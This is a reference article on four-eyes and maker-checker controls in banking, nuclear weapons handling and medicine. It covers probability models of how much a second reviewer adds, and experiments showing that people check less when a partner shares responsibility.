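# Four-eyes rules, maker-checker controls and diffusion of responsibility in layered review

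## What are four-eyes and maker-checker controls?

A four-eyes rule requires at least two people to check or approve an action before it takes effect. Banks apply such rules to payments, hospitals to some injections and infusions, air forces to nuclear weapons, and government departments to outgoing papers. In maker-checker control, the most common form in banking, one person (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) must approve it. "Dual control" and "dual approval" mean much the same, as do "two-person concept" and "two-man rule", which are used for weapons.

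Lawmakers continue to apply the idea in new areas. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Organisations also have people review drafts written by AI systems, assuming that more reviewers will find more errors. Whether the second person finds errors depends a good deal on the rule's purpose, and an ordinary bank payment is the simplest example.

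### One payment, from order to release

Suppose a customer at a bank in the United States asks a teller to send $25,000 to a supplier's account at another bank. The money will travel over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large or urgent payments between banks. The FFIEC, the council through which US bank supervisors set common standards, describes the next steps in its guidance *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*.

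An operator in the bank's wire room reads the order and keys the amount, the receiving bank's routing number and the account number into a terminal. Staff may also use a code word or call the customer back to make sure the order is genuine. The operator can query an order that looks wrong, or refuse to enter it, but cannot send the payment. The message goes to a second terminal, where another employee verifies that it is accurate and that someone with the authority to order the payment did so. The bank should transmit the message only if the checker approves it.

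Software settings partly determine how closely the checker has to look. FFIEC's *FedLine* (2003) describes these settings for the DOS program that banks then used to reach the Federal Reserve. A bank could mark any field of the payment message for verification, and the checker then had to retype that field. The checker only had to look at unmarked fields. The recommended minimum was to mark the dollar amount, and banks were to consider marking the account and routing numbers too. At a bank that marked only the amount, the checker had to retype it but could approve a wrong account number after only a glance. Microsoft's *Rekey Verification Stage* describes a similar check for messages on SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. The software blanks out chosen fields in the checker's copy, and the checker must fill them with values that exactly match the original.

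If the maker and checker both miss an error in a wire transfer, they cannot stop the payment once it is released. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's examiner module *Wire Transfers* (2024) describes Fedwire settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable, and a single payment can be as large as $999,999,999.99. The Michigan Office of Credit Unions' *Wire Transfers* (2018) explains that outgoing wires carry more risk than incoming ones because the sending institution no longer controls where the money ends up.

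The software also needed a rule for who counts as a second person, and the 2003 program offered three settings. The loosest let operators approve their own messages, so there was no dual control. The middle setting barred only the last person to change a message from approving it, so one operator could enter a payment, a colleague could correct a digit, and the first operator could then approve the result. The strictest barred anyone who had entered or changed the message. FFIEC recommended the strictest setting and accepted the middle one. Banks could also set a dollar threshold below which a payment needed no second person. The recommended threshold was zero, and any higher figure needed approval from the board of directors.

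Two weaknesses remained whatever the settings. Anyone with supervisor-level access could override the check, and an employee with two user IDs could enter a payment under one and approve it under the other. The FDIC still tells examiners to confirm that nobody with authority to send wires holds more than one set of credentials. Some checks are also still optional. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *ISO 20022 Post-Implementation Frequently Asked Questions*, which followed Fedwire's change of message format in July 2025, says that a supervisor must switch on second-person verification for messages that carry no money, such as a request that another bank send funds. The FFIEC concedes that fully separating duties may be difficult in a small bank, where one or two people may run the wire room part-time, and suggests rotating duties and reviewing payment orders internally instead.

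### Stopping fraud and catching mistakes

Most of these details address the risk that an employee will steal. The general remedy is segregation of duties, which means splitting a process among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. The FDIC asks examiners to check whether different staff set up access rights, originate payments and approve payments, and to look for separation of any other combination of duties that could "pose risk of fraud or other malfeasance". The federal government applies the same principle to its own spending. In the U.S. Treasury system for agency payments, a data entry operator creates a payment schedule and a certifying officer examines and certifies it. Treasury rules forbid one person to hold both roles for the same agency account.

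The Basel Core Principles, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes as a benchmark for national banking supervisors, call for "checks and balances (or 'four-eyes principle')" and list under that heading segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Double signatures and dual control stop a person from acting alone, while cross-checking tests whether the work is right. A bank can have many controls that stop people from acting alone and still do very little cross-checking.

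Much of a four-eyes rule's effect against fraud comes from deterrence. A clerk who wants to send the bank's money to a private account needs an accomplice, or a colleague careless enough to approve the payment without checking it, and cannot be sure of having either. Even a checker who is not very attentive can deter the clerk, as long as the clerk fears that the checker might examine this payment.

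The prospect of a check doesn't deter honest mistakes, because an operator who types 52,000 for 25,000 believes the payment is correct. To catch the error, the checker needs the original order, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, enough time, and the willingness to hold up a colleague's work. The bank's log shows that two people with separate credentials handled the payment, but not whether the second one read it. Hospitals have the same problem. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, warns that some staff treat the double check as nothing more than a second signature or biometric scan they need to carry on with the job.

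Requiring the checker to retype the amount is meant to make them look at it. This should work well against typing errors, since two people seldom mistype a figure the same way. It doesn't help when the customer wrote the wrong account number on the form, because both employees will copy it. ISMP makes the same distinction for medication errors. Some errors, such as a slip in calculating a dose, originate with one person, and a second person working separately will rarely repeat them. Others come from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, which can mislead the second person too. An error that several reviewers miss for the same reason is a common-cause error, and adding reviewers who share the cause is a poor way to find it.

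Checking is also harder because errors are rare. In breast cancer screening, only about three to five cases in a thousand contain a cancer, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), and earlier research on visual search found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Payment checkers are presumably in a similar position, though reading a payment is a different task from reading an X-ray.

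Banks tend to promote the control as useful against both fraud and error. Citi, marketing dual approval to business customers, presents it as a way to spot suspicious transactions and protect employees from unintended errors. It can do both, but it is less reliable against errors, as Citibank found in 2020 when three people approved a payment that sent out $894 million by mistake. If the checker never reads anything, the control can still deter fraud for longer than it can catch errors, but only until a dishonest clerk finds out.

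### The same requirement outside banks

The strictest version applies to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) describes a two-person concept meant to prevent and detect any chance for a lone person to make a mistake or do something forbidden to a weapon, its delivery system or a critical part. Crews mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may have the chance to tamper unobserved. Missile silos add a physical barrier. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that an action can require turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

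The Air Force requires more than the presence of two people, which is all that keys can enforce. Each team member must hold a certification of personal reliability, have completed the training, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and an unqualified person may enter only when escorted by a qualified pair. Team members must also act immediately to prevent or stop an incorrect procedure, and report it. The instruction allows exceptions for emergencies, and briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if that colleague had no opportunity to do harm. It explicitly covers both purposes of the control, because the second person must be able to recognise a mistake as well as witness a crime.

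Aviation relies on cross-checking more than on approval. Cymek, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, gives the example of highly automated aircraft and ships, where two or more people monitor the autopilot and take over if it fails, without needing prior approval. Airport baggage X-ray screening works differently: one screener flags suspicious bags and another examines them. The second screener can clear a harmless bag but, if only flagged bags are passed on, cannot find a knife that the first screener missed.

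In medicine, ISMP recommends an independent double check, in which two people separately check the same parts of a task without knowing each other's results. For a chemotherapy dose, a pharmacist recalculates the amount, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then checks the order and recalculates the dose from scratch before comparing the result with the syringe. Holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains five units of insulin does not qualify, because the colleague has been told what answer to expect. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to do the check together. ISMP also advises hospitals to use double checks sparingly. Barcode scanning is more reliable for confirming that the right patient is getting the right drug, but a human double check may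 be better for catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

### Describing a review, and the people in it

The pharmacist and the nurse are doing layered review, in which two or more people review the same work. In parallel review, they work on it at the same time, like two pilots watching one autopilot. In sequential review, they work on it one after another, like the maker and the checker.

A review is blind if the reviewer cannot see what the other reviewers found or decided, and open if a later reviewer can see an earlier one's marks or approval. Cymek and other researchers use the terms "blinded" and "nonblinded". An ordinary payment check is open because the checker sees the message as the maker typed it. Hiding the amount from the checker makes the check blind for that field. The danger of open review is anchoring, in which an earlier judgement pulls the reviewer's own towards it,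 as the insulin question shows. However, open review also lets the second reviewer correct the first one's marks.

Judging whether these controls work requires two measures, detection rates and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer or a team finds. If a draft contains ten errors and one reviewer finds six, the detection rate is 60 per cent. If a second reviewer finds five, but the first had already found four of them, the pair have found seven, or 70 per cent, and the second reviewer has added only one. A false alarm is an objection to something that was correct. Detection rates mean little without counting false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every line will find every error. Cymek mentions a study of mammogram readings in which a high rate of false alarms outweighed the extra cancers that a second reader found.

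Two ideas from social psychology explain why the second reviewer might add less than expected. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. The idea comes from experiments in which people pulled less hard on a rope, or clapped more quietly, in a group than by themselves. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible because others are responsible too. It goes back to John Darley and Bibb Latané, who found in 1968 that people who overheard a stranger's apparent seizure were less likely to help if they believed others could also hear it. Diffusion is a feeling, while loafing is behavior that a researcher can time, so a reviewer might feel less responsible and still work hard. People also sometimes try harder beside others, particularly when somebody can tell their contributions apart or when they think a partner is weak.

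ISMP lists diffusion of responsibility, where staff assume that someone else will catch any mistake, among the common causes of failed double checks. It also reports that many practitioners worry about their own errors and see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of a double check.

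## How much should a second reviewer add in theory?

A reviewer who finds 70 per cent of the errors in the work they check will find 70 out of 100 and miss 30. A second reviewer who is just as good, and no more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it, will find 70 per cent of those 30, or 21 more, bringing the total to 91. A third such reviewer will find about six of the remaining nine.

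If each reviewer independently misses a share m of the errors, two reviewers both miss m² of them, so together they find 1 − m². When m = 0.3, two reviewers find 91 per cent of the errors (1 − 0.3²) and three find 97.3 per cent (1 − 0.3³). Cymek works through the same figures, then warns that people who repeat each other's checks are rarely fully independent.

Even in this best case, the gains shrink quickly. The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points, the third about six, and a fourth would add fewer than two, although each spends as long on the work as the first.

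### Either can block, or both must object

More reviewers also means more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to 5 per cent of correct items. If either can block an item, a correct one gets through only when both pass it, which happens 0.95² = 90.25 per cent of the time. The pair's false alarm rate is therefore 9.75 per cent, nearly double that of one reviewer.

An organisation could instead block an item only when both reviewers object. False alarms then fall to 0.05² = 0.25 per cent, but the pair stop only 0.7² = 49 per cent of errors, fewer than the 70 per cent one reviewer would stop alone.

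In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both people approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and the second person looks only at what the first rejected. If each person independently approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

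A four-eyes rule on payments is a hierarchy in this sense. Sah and Stiglitz judge its value by looking at split decisions, where one person approves and the other rejects. The second review is useful only if the organisation would be right to stop such cases. Its value rises as bad projects become more common, and as the loss from a bad project grows relative to the gain from a good one.

When errors are rare, a second reviewer can add many more false alarms than caught errors. Suppose 10 payments in 1,000 are faulty. One reviewer stops seven of them, along with about 50 sound payments. Two reviewers, either of whom can block a payment, stop about nine faulty payments and 97 sound ones. The second reviewer therefore catches about two more errors and raises about 47 more false alarms, or roughly 22 for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means a phone call to the customer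 and an error means an irrevocable wire to the wrong account. It might not be in mammography, where a false alarm means calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

With three or more people, an organisation can do better than a single reviewer on both measures at once. Sah and Stiglitz consider committees that act on a set number of votes, and also combinations of the two simple forms, such as two separate pairs where the unanimous approval of either pair is enough. Applying their formulas to the same reviewer gives these results:

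| Arrangement | Faulty items stopped | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% |
| Two, either can block | 91% | 9.75% |
| Two, both must object | 49% | 0.25% |
| Three, any one can block | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Three, two must object | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| Two pairs, someone in each pair must object | 82.8% | 0.95% |

Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers of this kind, an organisation could screen perfectly using very fallible people, as long as their judgements are better than chance. Only the cost of the reviews prevents this. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they then work out the best size for each type of organisation by weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

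The result depends on multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the reviewers err independently. Errors with a common cause violate that condition. Sah and Stiglitz also say that they leave out incentives.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half the errors in a document are easy and a reviewer finds 95 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and the reviewer finds 45 per cent. The reviewer finds 70 per cent overall. Two such reviewers working separately will find nearly all the easy errors and about 70 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of just under 85 per cent. If every error were equally hard to find, they would find 91 per cent.

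Engineers who study nuclear safety have a standard way of allowing for this. It comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They treat dependence as a scale. At one end is zero dependence, where the first person's failure makes no difference to the second person's chance of failing. At the other is complete dependence, where the second person always fails if the first one did. Written as a formula, the second reviewer's chance of missing an error that the first has missed is

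m + d(1 − m),

where m is the share that a reviewer misses when working alone and d is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Swain and Guttmann place three levels between the ends: low dependence at 5 per cent of the way, moderate at about 15 per cent and high at 50 per cent. The exact fractions are 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. For a reviewer who misses 30 per cent, the formula gives:

| Dependence | Second reviewer misses this share of what the first missed | Errors the pair find |
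|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 40% | 88% |
| High | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 70% |

Moderate dependence costs surprisingly little here. High dependence roughly halves the second reviewer's contribution, from 21 points to 10.5.

Dependence multiplies a pair's misses by far more when the reviewers are good. Swain and Guttmann had in mind tasks that people rarely get wrong. If each reviewer misses one error in 100, an independent pair will miss one in 10,000. With high dependence, the pair will miss about one in 200, or 50 times as many. For the reviewer who misses 30 per cent, the same level of dependence only about doubles the pair's misses. An organisation with excellent reviewers therefore has more reason to worry about whether they miss the same errors.

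Choosing the level of dependence to assume between a worker and a checker takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann call full independence "most unusual" and think complete dependence is unlikely too. They advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, and when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities.

Their clearest example is someone who checks their own tax return. Adding up a column again straight away in the same order is highly dependent on the first attempt, because a 3 that looked like an 8 will probably look like one again. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, and starting afresh the next day makes the arithmetic practically independent. Delay and a change of method help against slips like these, but they do very little against a mistaken belief. If an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the taxpayer will probably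 misread it the same way the next day.

For routine checking in a power plant, Swain and Guttmann suggest assuming that a checker misses 10 per cent of errors with a written procedure and 20 per cent without one. They assume a second checker misses half of the remaining errors, and they give no credit for a third or any later checker, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the task as "make-work". Two checkers with written procedures would therefore catch 95 per cent of errors, compared with 99 per cent if each checker's misses were independent of the other's.

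These numbers are educated guesses. Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, and drew on studies of factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. In one experiment they cite, by Harris and Chaney, experienced inspectors examined the output of an electronics plant several times. The first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and the next two raised the total to about 60 and then 75 per cent. If every inspector would have found 45 per cent alone, independent inspections would have raised it to 70 and then 83 per cent, and the second inspection's result implies a dependence of about 40 per cent, between the moderate and high levels. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann suspected that inspectors would do worse in ordinary work, since these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge.

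Swain and Guttmann offered the 5, 15 and 50 per cent levels in THERP, the handbook's method, as interim values and expected better ones to replace them. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts still use the equations unchanged more than four decades later, although the values never had a documented technical basis. They tried to estimate dependence from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and got values from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. With dependence in that range, the example pair would catch between 87 and 70 per cent of errors.

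That is weak evidence about reviewers. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, presumably with more consistent mistakes than two different people would make. The evidence still suggests that analysts should not treat "low dependence" as a safe default. The NRC has since developed a newer model that represents how a first failure changes the context in which people take later actions.

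### How far effort would have to fall

So far, the second reviewer has either helped or made no difference. A pair can do worse than one person only if at least one of them works less carefully because the other is there.

Swain and Guttmann called one version of this worry a misconception, namely that workers become so careless when they know of a checker that the organisation would be better off without one. If the checker catches 90 per cent of errors, the worker would have to make more than ten times as many for the check to do net harm, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the kind of work they covered. If the checker catches 70 per cent, the worker's error rate would still have to more than triple.

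This argument assumes that the checker does check, and Swain and Guttmann describe a case in which that assumption failed. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part in his own procedures, then watch the assembler apply it with a metered wrench. In practice, the assembler called over an inspector who was a friend and told him the torque. The assembler then turned the wrench while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, until the inspector told him to stop. Because the two men together did only one person's work, an analyst who assumed the inspector would catch 90 per cent of errors would have put the chance of failure ten times too low.

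Now suppose both reviewers slacken. If each finds a share q of the errors and their misses stay independent, together they find 1 − (1 − q)². This drops below 70 per cent only when q is less than 1 − √0.3, or about 45 per cent. Each would have to lose more than a third of their usual detection rate before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer. If only one slackens, the pair can't do worse, since the other still finds 70 per cent.

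The more dependent the two reviewers are, the smaller the drop in effort that makes the pair worse than a single reviewer. With moderate dependence, this happens when each finds less than 49 per cent of errors, and with high dependence, when each finds less than 58 per cent. With complete dependence, any fall in both reviewers' effort is enough. The danger is therefore greatest when two similar people both relax a little, which is easier to imagine than two people each losing a third of their performance. Experiments are needed to measure how much effort actually falls, and those that Cymek reviews found a drop in some arrangements and none in others.

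### Who bears the cost of a missed error

Instead of assuming a drop in effort, one can ask how much checking is worth a reviewer's while. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for one person checking a draft written by an AI system, using a formula from the theory of search that Koopman published in 1946. If the draft contains an error, someone who searches for V minutes finds it with probability

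1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The early minutes are the most productive, and the chance of success never quite reaches 100 per cent.

If κ is five minutes, the reviewer who finds 70 per cent of errors reads for about six minutes. Someone who reads for three minutes finds 45 per cent, the rate at which two independent reviewers together match that one reviewer. They match because, in this model, the share of errors found depends only on total reading time, so a pair does worse than one reader only when their combined reading time is shorter.

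Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that the reviewer knows how often drafts are wrong, and that an error which escapes costs a fixed amount of time later. Let that cost, c, be 600 minutes, and let repairs cost nothing. Another minute of reading is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute later on. If a share r of drafts still carry an unfound error, one more minute will find it in about r/κ of the drafts and save rc/κ minutes on average. The reviewer should therefore stop when rc/κ = 1, which means

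r = κ/c = 5/600 = 0.83 per cent.

In Lijo's example, allowing ten minutes for a repair changes this only to 0.85 per cent. The stopping point doesn't depend on how many drafts were wrong to begin with. Worse drafts get a longer reading and end up with the same error rate. If fewer than 0.83 per cent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should not check them at all. On these figures, finding 70 per cent of errors is sensible only if one draft in 36 contains an error.

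Lijo's model has only one reviewer, and the extension to two is this reference's own. Suppose the two reviewers are equally skilled and look for the same kind of error, so their search times add up. Each decides how long to read by weighing the time they spend against the part of the 600 minutes they expect to bear.

If each reviewer expects to bear the full cost, another minute of reading by either has the same value as it had for the sole reviewer, so they stop at the same point, with 0.83 per cent of drafts still wrong. Together they again read for six minutes and find 70 per cent of the errors, whether they read for three minutes each or one reads for six while the other only signs. To find 91 per cent, both would have to read for six minutes regardless of what the other does, and under this calculation they have no reason to.

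If each reviewer expects to lose only 300 minutes from an escaped error, half the total, they stop reading when 5/300 = 1.67 per cent of drafts are still wrong. Twice as many errors then escape as with one reviewer. In the running example, the two reviewers read for a total of about two and a half minutes and find 40 per cent of the errors.

Adding more reviewers makes it worse. Three reviewers who each bear a third of the loss find 10 per cent of the errors. With four, the first minute of reading would save each of them only 50 seconds, so nobody reads anything.

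The organisation's total time per draft, including reading and the time later lost to escaped errors, is about 11 minutes with one reviewer, 12.6 with the pair who split the blame, and 16.7 with no review. The pair are therefore better than no review but worse than one person who knows that the job is theirs.

The order of review can also shift work onto the second reviewer. If the second reviewer knows how long the first one read and always makes up the shortfall, a selfish first reviewer has no reason to read at all, because each minute they read only saves their colleague a minute. When neither knows what the other has done, the model determines the total reading time but not how the reviewers divide it.

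A reviewer who bears half the loss from an escaped error should check as much as one who bears all of it but believes the draft is half as likely to be wrong. Lijo calls underestimating the chance of error "over-trust" and shows that it never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors, whatever the shape of the detection curve. The two-reviewer result should therefore hold in direction under a more realistic curve, although the exact doubling depends on the exponential one. Lijo's only test of the model used AI reviewers, which tended to check either everything or nothing.

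The assumption that reviewers choose their effort selfishly is probably the most open to challenge. Few employees lose time over their own mistakes, and many read carefully because they think it is their job. They do face blame, embarrassment and a bad conscience, and the result depends on whether these shrink when somebody else has also signed. They don't have to shrink, since an organisation can hold both signatories fully responsible for the same error. But the practitioners who told ISMP that the main purpose of a double check was to share responsibility seem closer to the case where each signatory bears half of it.

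The assumption that both reviewers look for the same kind of error matters just as much. Suppose an accountant checks the figures in a contract, a lawyer checks the clauses, and neither could find the other's errors. Then neither can leave the work to the other, and every error the lawyer finds is one the accountant would have missed. Each will still stop checking too early if they split the blame for missed errors, but if each is fully responsible for their own part, the second reviewer adds as much as the first.

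## Do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Darley and Latané's seizure experiment gives an idea of how much less people do when they think others could act instead. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned having seizures, and later began to choke and ask for help. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four others.

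For the person having the seizure, having more listeners would roughly make up for each one being less likely to act. If five listeners each act with a probability of 31 per cent, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. The chance is 86 per cent with two listeners at 62 per cent each, and 85 per cent with a single listener. The figures for two and five listeners are only calculated from the averages, since every student was in fact alone.

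Bystanders also have an easier task than checkers. The students knew something was wrong and only had to decide whether to act. A checker has to search for an error that probably isn't there, and someone who searches half-heartedly may never learn what they missed. Experiments on effort are closer to checking.

### What makes people slacken

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, published the original rope-pulling results in 1913. Groups pulled with less force per person than individuals did, but bad timing could explain the difference. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues ruled this out by telling blindfolded people who were pulling alone that others were pulling too. They still pulled less hard, as Schimmel and Daniel recount in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*.

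In 1979, Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to make as much noise as they could, alone and in groups. According to the textbook chapter *Confronting and Preventing Social Loafing*, the sound pressure per person averaged 3.7 dynes per square centimetre alone, 2.6 in pairs, 1.8 in fours and 1.5 in sixes. Voices can partly cancel each other out, so the researchers repeated the test with people who wore headphones and only believed that others were shouting with them. These people shouted at 82 per cent of their solo level when they thought they had one companion, and at 74 per cent when they thought they had five. So they made less effort when they thought others were shouting too, but the drop was much smaller than the first figures suggest.

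In 1993 Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing in a meta-analysis. On average, people's effort was 0.44 standard deviations lower on collective tasks than on individual ones, which means the average person in a group tried less hard than about two thirds of the people working alone. Karau and Williams argue that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. People should therefore loaf most when nobody can tell their contribution from the others', when it duplicates someone else's, or when their partner is good enough to manage without them. Cymek lists all three among the conditions that earlier researchers found to increase loafing.

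This account suggests that people are likely to put less effort into double checks. The organisation asks a competent colleague to repeat the work, so each person's check matters only if the other makes a mistake, and the signatures don't show who checked carefully.

A newer and larger meta-analysis found instead that teamwork had no overall effect on effort. *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined 622 comparisons of effort alone and in teams, with a total sample of 320,632. Some kinds of teamwork raised effort and others lowered it, depending mainly on whether the team could do without a member's contribution and whether members could compare themselves with one another. Whether someone might evaluate members individually also made a difference.

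The two averages conflict less than they seem. Torka explains in TU Dortmund's *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021) that researchers had usually studied either gains in motivation or losses, and Karau and Williams had pooled research on loafing. Neither average helps much in predicting what two people in a wire room will do. The conditions they work under are a better guide, and when two people repeat the same check, most of those conditions suggest they will lose motivation.

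Torka and colleagues also found that people who worked harder in a team said so, while people who slacked off did not report it. A manager will therefore learn little from asking reviewers whether they still check carefully.

### Two people watching one automated plant

Only a few researchers have measured how much people check when someone else is checking at the same time. The main experiments, by Dietrich Manzey's group at the Technische Universität Berlin, use a simulated chemical plant control room.

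The participant supervises software that runs a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the software displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. The participant can let this pass or click to see the raw readings. In the version that Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), a full check meant opening two readings. The chamber disappeared if the participant didn't start checking within five seconds, and each click added three seconds. As in most offices, checking competed with other work, because the participant also had to calculate chemical orders in their head and change the coolant in two vessels by working valves in the right sequence.

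Domeinski and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind in 2007. Participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same software checked it significantly less often than those who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. But this did not settle whether two people are better than one. Cymek and colleagues point out that people working alone had checked so much that a pair had little room to do better, and that nobody had compared a pair's combined checking with one person's.

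The 2016 experiment was meant to fill that gap. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, each saw 144 chambers in about 48 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a crewmate at the next workstation, behind a partition. Crewmates shared only the monitoring task and were told that only the team's performance would count. If one caught a fault, the other would not be alerted, but both would get credit.

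The teamwork was partly staged. To make it convincing, the experimenter introduced the partners to each other, and each had to wait for the other to type in an IP address before starting. The software never actually failed, so the experiment measured checking and not the detection of errors. The last row of this table is a calculation, and the others are the averages that Cymek and colleagues report:

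| Who was checking | Chambers fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
| Pair, counting chambers that at least one member checked | 125 |
| Pair, if each had checked as much as a person working alone | 137 |

Each member of a pair checked a quarter fewer chambers than a person working alone. Together, the pair covered 13 more chambers than one person did, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time). Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

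That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. If the two groups were the same size, there were only nine pairs, so the study could easily have missed a real gain. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that loafing removed roughly half of the second person's expected contribution. Two people who each checked 112 chambers independently would together have covered about 137, so the second person should have added 25 chambers but added 13.

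Even those 13 chambers took a lot of work. The two members of a pair made 169 full checks in total, 57 more than one person alone, and 44 of the 169 repeated a check the partner had made. Still, the pair did about 50% more checking than one person, whereas two selfish reviewers in the search model would together do no more than one.

The trend over time is more worrying than the average. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people in pairs checked slightly less. The pairs were ahead for the first eight minutes, but their lead then almost vanished, except in one four-minute block. The session lasted 48 minutes, and a payment checker's shift is much longer. Cymek and colleagues say that longer experiments are needed to find out whether the decline continues.

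When asked, people working alone agreed strongly that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring, with a median of 4 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people in pairs. This mainly confirms that they had understood the instructions. Although people in pairs had checked a quarter less, the groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they had been or how well they thought they had done. This fits what Torka and colleagues found about self-reports.

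### What happens when people expect individual feedback

If people check less because nobody can tell who did what, the effect should disappear when each person's work can be identified. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) tested this in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, using the same kind of simulated plant. They randomly assigned 46 participants to three groups. Participants in the first group worked alone, and those in the second worked with a crewmate. Those in the third also had a crewmate, but knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and give them feedback on it.

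People who had a crewmate and expected no feedback checked significantly less than people in either of the other groups. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting feedback reduced the drop in checking.

Cymek then ran two more experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which also compared a pair's combined results with those of one person. Participants again worked alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner knew that only the team's performance would count, while others expected individual feedback afterward.

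When people working in pairs did not expect individual feedback, they made significantly fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When they did expect individual feedback, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pair did better than a single person.

Whether a 25 per cent loss cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how good people are alone. Suppose a person working alone finds a share s of the failures, and each member of a pair finds 0.75s. If their misses are independent, the pair find

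1 − (1 − 0.75s)².

Suppose two people each find a quarter fewer failures when someone else is checking too, and their misses are independent. If each would find 70 per cent alone, together they still find 77 per cent. That is better than one person, but well below the 91 per cent they would find at full effort. The benefit of the second person disappears when each would find 8/9 of the failures alone, or about 89 per cent. Each then finds two thirds, and together they find 89 per cent, the same as one person alone. The pair do worse than one person above that level and keep part of the gain below it.

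So Cymek's result does not show that two checkers are generally no better than one. A loss of this size cancels the benefit of a second checker when people working alone already find nearly nine in ten failures, or when partners tend to miss the same ones. Organisations with excellent checkers are the most likely to lose that benefit, because the first checker leaves little for the second to find.

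The effect of feedback is encouraging because participants only had to expect it. They were to receive it after the experiment, so it could not have taught them to check better while they worked. But an employer would have to keep the promise, since staff would soon notice if no feedback came. The employer would also need evidence of how each person had checked. In the laboratory, a computer logged every reading that a participant opened, which is far more detail than a signature on a form provides.

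### When a partner makes people work harder

Social compensation is extra effort to make up for a weak partner. In *Social loafing and social compensation*, Williams and Karau (1991) predicted that people would work harder collectively than individually if they expected little of their co-workers and the task was meaningful. In their experiments, people came up with ideas that counted either towards a pooled total or towards their own. As predicted, participants produced more for the pool when they had reason to think that their partner would not contribute much.

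The same reasoning applies to checking. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that people in a backup role adjust their effort to how reliable the rest of the system seems, and studied this with a routine error-checking task. People may therefore check more carefully if their partner has a reputation for missing things, and less carefully if the partner is known for catching everything. But they can compensate for a weak partner only if they know the partner is weak, and two people who check at the same time without seeing each other's work have only reputation to go on. Someone who checks after a colleague may have better evidence, as in Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), where second inspectors did not reduce their effort even when they had heard that their predecessor was highly experienced.

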